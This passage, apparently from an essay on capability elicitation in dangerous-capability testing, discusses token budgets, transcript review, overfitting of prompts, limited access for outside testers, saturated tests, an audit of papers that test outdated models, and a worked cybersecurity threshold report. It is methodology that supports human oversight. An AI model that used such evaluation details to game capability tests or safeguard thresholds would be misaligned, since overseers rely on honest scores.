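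Neither protocol works unless somebody reads what the model did, because a score alone can't distinguish a broken tool from a weak model. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* looked for refusals, faulty tool use and other patterns of failure in 6,390 transcripts from the institute's tests. Many such transcripts run to dozens of pages, so reading them all by hand soon becomes impractical.

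### How much computing to allow

Once the tools work, the token budget may matter more than the prompt. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that about 8% of the tasks in the institute's collection of short cybersecurity challenges required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required 50 million. On two sets of software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved agents' performance by about 25%.

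Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated cybersecurity horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also made the trend across the past year's models about 60% steeper. At that rate, a doubling time of four months under the lower limit would become two and a half months under the higher one. Plans that officials base on such trends therefore depend partly on the token limit testers choose.

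METR's protocol already tied the budget to the length of the task in 2024. It recommends spending at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. For an eight-hour task and a worker paid $100 an hour, the minimum is $1,600, which would buy the agent 320 million tokens if a million cost $5 on average. A fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens would cost $12.50, which under METR's rule is enough for a task of less than four minutes.

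More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that scores can also level off because of the test itself. If a scaffold stops every run after 50 actions, a larger token budget will make little difference, even if the model could otherwise have used it.

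UK AISI also suggests looking at the cost of each success, which should fall at first as the budget grows and then rise as agents spend tokens on hopeless runs. Here is an invented test of 100 tasks:

| Token limit per task | Tasks solved | Total tokens used | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 100 million | 20 million |
| 5 million | 40 | 400 million | 10 million |
| 50 million | 50 | 3,000 million | 60 million |

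The middle limit has the lowest cost per success, so a company deciding whether to use the agent might choose it. A tester trying to rule out a danger should also try the largest limit, which reveals ten more tasks the model can do. An attacker who needs only one of those tasks may be willing to pay more for it.

Spending more on an evaluation does not make up for a poor set-up. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a web-browsing test on which one combination of scaffold and model cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. The models differed too, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

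I expect testers with limited money to gain the most by reading transcripts and fixing the faults they find, and the next most by raising the token limit until the score stops rising. Fine-tuning should come first if the model doesn't yet follow instructions reliably, and it is necessary in any case if the attackers might have the model's weights. For a strong model, trying dozens of polite or forceful phrasings is probably the worst use of the budget.

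### When elicitation makes a score too high

Repeatedly adjusting a prompt to the test tasks favours lucky templates and can also tailor the agent to those tasks, so the score eventually reflects the testers' own work. For example, if an agent fails a task because its browser can't read a particular website, testers might add code for that site. The score would go up, but the agent would be no better at using other sites. METR therefore classes this as a tradeoff rather than a simple bug.

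A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that testers have fitted their method too closely to the development tasks. Unusual patterns of results can also signal a problem. For example, an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task may be guessing, or the task may have two reasonable interpretations. Successes on very hard tasks may also be lucky guesses.

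METR requires stronger evidence for removing successes than for removing failures. Testers who suspect that a model has memorised a task should not drop it because of a high score alone. They need specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution. They should change and rerun a task for being too easy only if it has a clear bug or if people now find it much easier than before. Both rules leave some undeserved successes in the score, which seems acceptable in tests for dangerous abilities because the developer running them would usually prefer a low result.

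### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is the right way to read a score, but it leaves open how much higher the company should assume the model's ability is. Two developers could both accept the principle, yet one could add a margin of 2 points and the other 20.

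*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends more specific steps. Developers should usually give the model a browser and a code interpreter, allow many attempts where an attacker could make them, and read transcripts to find and fix spurious failures. Training the model on similar tasks counts as a bonus. Developers should also run important tests on smaller models to forecast how scores will rise with training compute. A forecast could help set the margin, but it would be unreliable if developers elicited the small models' abilities less well than the large model's.

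Outside testers have sometimes had too little time to follow such advice. METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which was not long enough to resolve the model's spurious failures. Small changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Access has since improved a great deal. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of AI development, and saw private information about how the companies used those models.

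Readers outside the companies still have trouble checking the results. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least see where they are relying on trust. The assessment concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it isn't an example of a hidden prompt or scaffold. But details of elicitation could be just as sensitive, because a method that improves a model's performance is useful to competitors.

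### Tests that strong models outgrow

Better elicitation can't make a test informative if the model has already solved most of it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours. METR's test had few tasks that long, and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so an elicitation method that doubled the length of tasks the model could complete would be hard to detect.

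The human times are a problem even without saturation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The estimated doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A rule that applies safeguards at a fixed number of hours therefore needs a wider margin than a forecast of the trend does.

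In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. On one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's employees didn't consider any of them useful. On another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

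Open-ended tasks are hard to grade, which also makes elicitation harder. A program can mark 1,000 attempts at a coding problem overnight, but a person has to read 1,000 proposed evaluations. Testers therefore can't easily search for the best prompt, train the model on its successes, or check whether one attempt in a hundred was good. Models' failures on such tasks may well show a real weakness in judgement, but testers have had much less chance than in programming to find out whether better elicitation would fix them.

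### Old models and missing settings in academic papers

A simpler problem is that academic papers often test models that stronger ones have already replaced. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research, for papers published from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used a language model to screen 112,303 titles and abstracts, and identified 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model. They also used it to read the full text of 4,766 of these papers and record how the tests were run.

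The audit used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. Each paper's gap is the score of the best model available at the time of the test minus the score of the best model the paper tested. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It grew by about 4 points a year. In papers from early 2026, the best model tested was most often GPT-4o, released in 2024.

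The typical paper was behind under every assumption about when testing took place, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. In the 746 papers that gave usable dates, it was 3.52. These papers may be more careful in other ways, so this figure may be too low for the rest.

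Another result depended on the recorded release date of one model. In 4,014 papers, researchers had tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, with release dates no more than 90 days apart. The median difference was 12.63 points. But 2,588 of these papers had used GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, and the two models' recorded dates were exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day excluded those papers, and the median fell to 8.54 points.

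The evidence on missing settings is stronger. Among full-text papers for which each setting was relevant, 71.9% described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% reported whether a model that could use tools was given any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every relevant setting. The share was 3% in 2026, so reporting has improved slightly. An unreported setting isn't necessarily a bad one, because some researchers may have used excellent scaffolds without mentioning them.

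Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several modest weaknesses could add up. If nine features of a test each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, the test shows

0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

of what the model can do. Using published results from SWE-bench Verified, they sketch a fall from 80.8% to 9.9% over nine steps. This is much weaker evidence than it looks. They estimated six of the steps from the nearest available comparisons, and the three that they took from measured results also switched to an older model. A good scaffold can also make up for a weak prompt, so the losses needn't multiply.

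The lag matters because an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not learn that the study used a small model with no tools. Papers with negative conclusions did not test significantly weaker models than papers with positive ones, so sceptical researchers aren't especially to blame. The audit did not rerun any of the studies, so some of the failures might persist in the newest models. It proposes a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers details such as the exact model, the test date, the reasoning setting and the tools. Most of these would take one sentence to report.

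### A worked report

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model can complete 70% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. The threat is a skilled group that has stolen the weights and can spend up to 30 million tokens on each task. A useful report might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Helpful-only version, 3 November snapshot, highest reasoning setting |
| Dates of test | 10 to 21 November |
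| Tasks | 60 for development and 200 for the test, none of them public |
| Scaffold | Command line, Python and browser; full code attached |
| Templates tried | 12, all attached; testers chose one using the development tasks |
| Score before fine-tuning | Mean of 46% across the 12 templates; 53% with the chosen one |
| Fine-tuning | On solutions to 40 development tasks; test score rose to 59% |
| Failures | Testers read all 82 and fixed 10 spurious ones; 6 succeeded when rerun |
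| Final score | 124 of 200, or 62% |
| Scorer | A program checks whether the agent reached the goal; a person agreed with it on all 50 runs checked |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per task; the same set-up scored 50% with 1 million |
| Margin | 9 points |

The testers chose the template before seeing any scores on the test tasks, so another template may have scored higher than 53%.

The final score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 69%. Without a margin, the developer could say that the model was below the threshold. But the score rose by 12 points when the token budget increased tenfold, and the attackers could afford three times as much again. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, that adds

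12 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 6 points.

The other 3 points of the margin come from a second team, which spent a week trying to beat the method and raised the score by 3 points on 100 further tasks. Adding both parts of the margin brings the estimate to 71%. The two gains might overlap, which would make the margin a little too large, but the team may also have missed something that attackers would find.

The developer should therefore add the safeguards, or at least run the test again with 30 million tokens per task before deciding it doesn't need them. The second run would cost up to three times as much as the first and would replace the extrapolated 6 points with a measurement.
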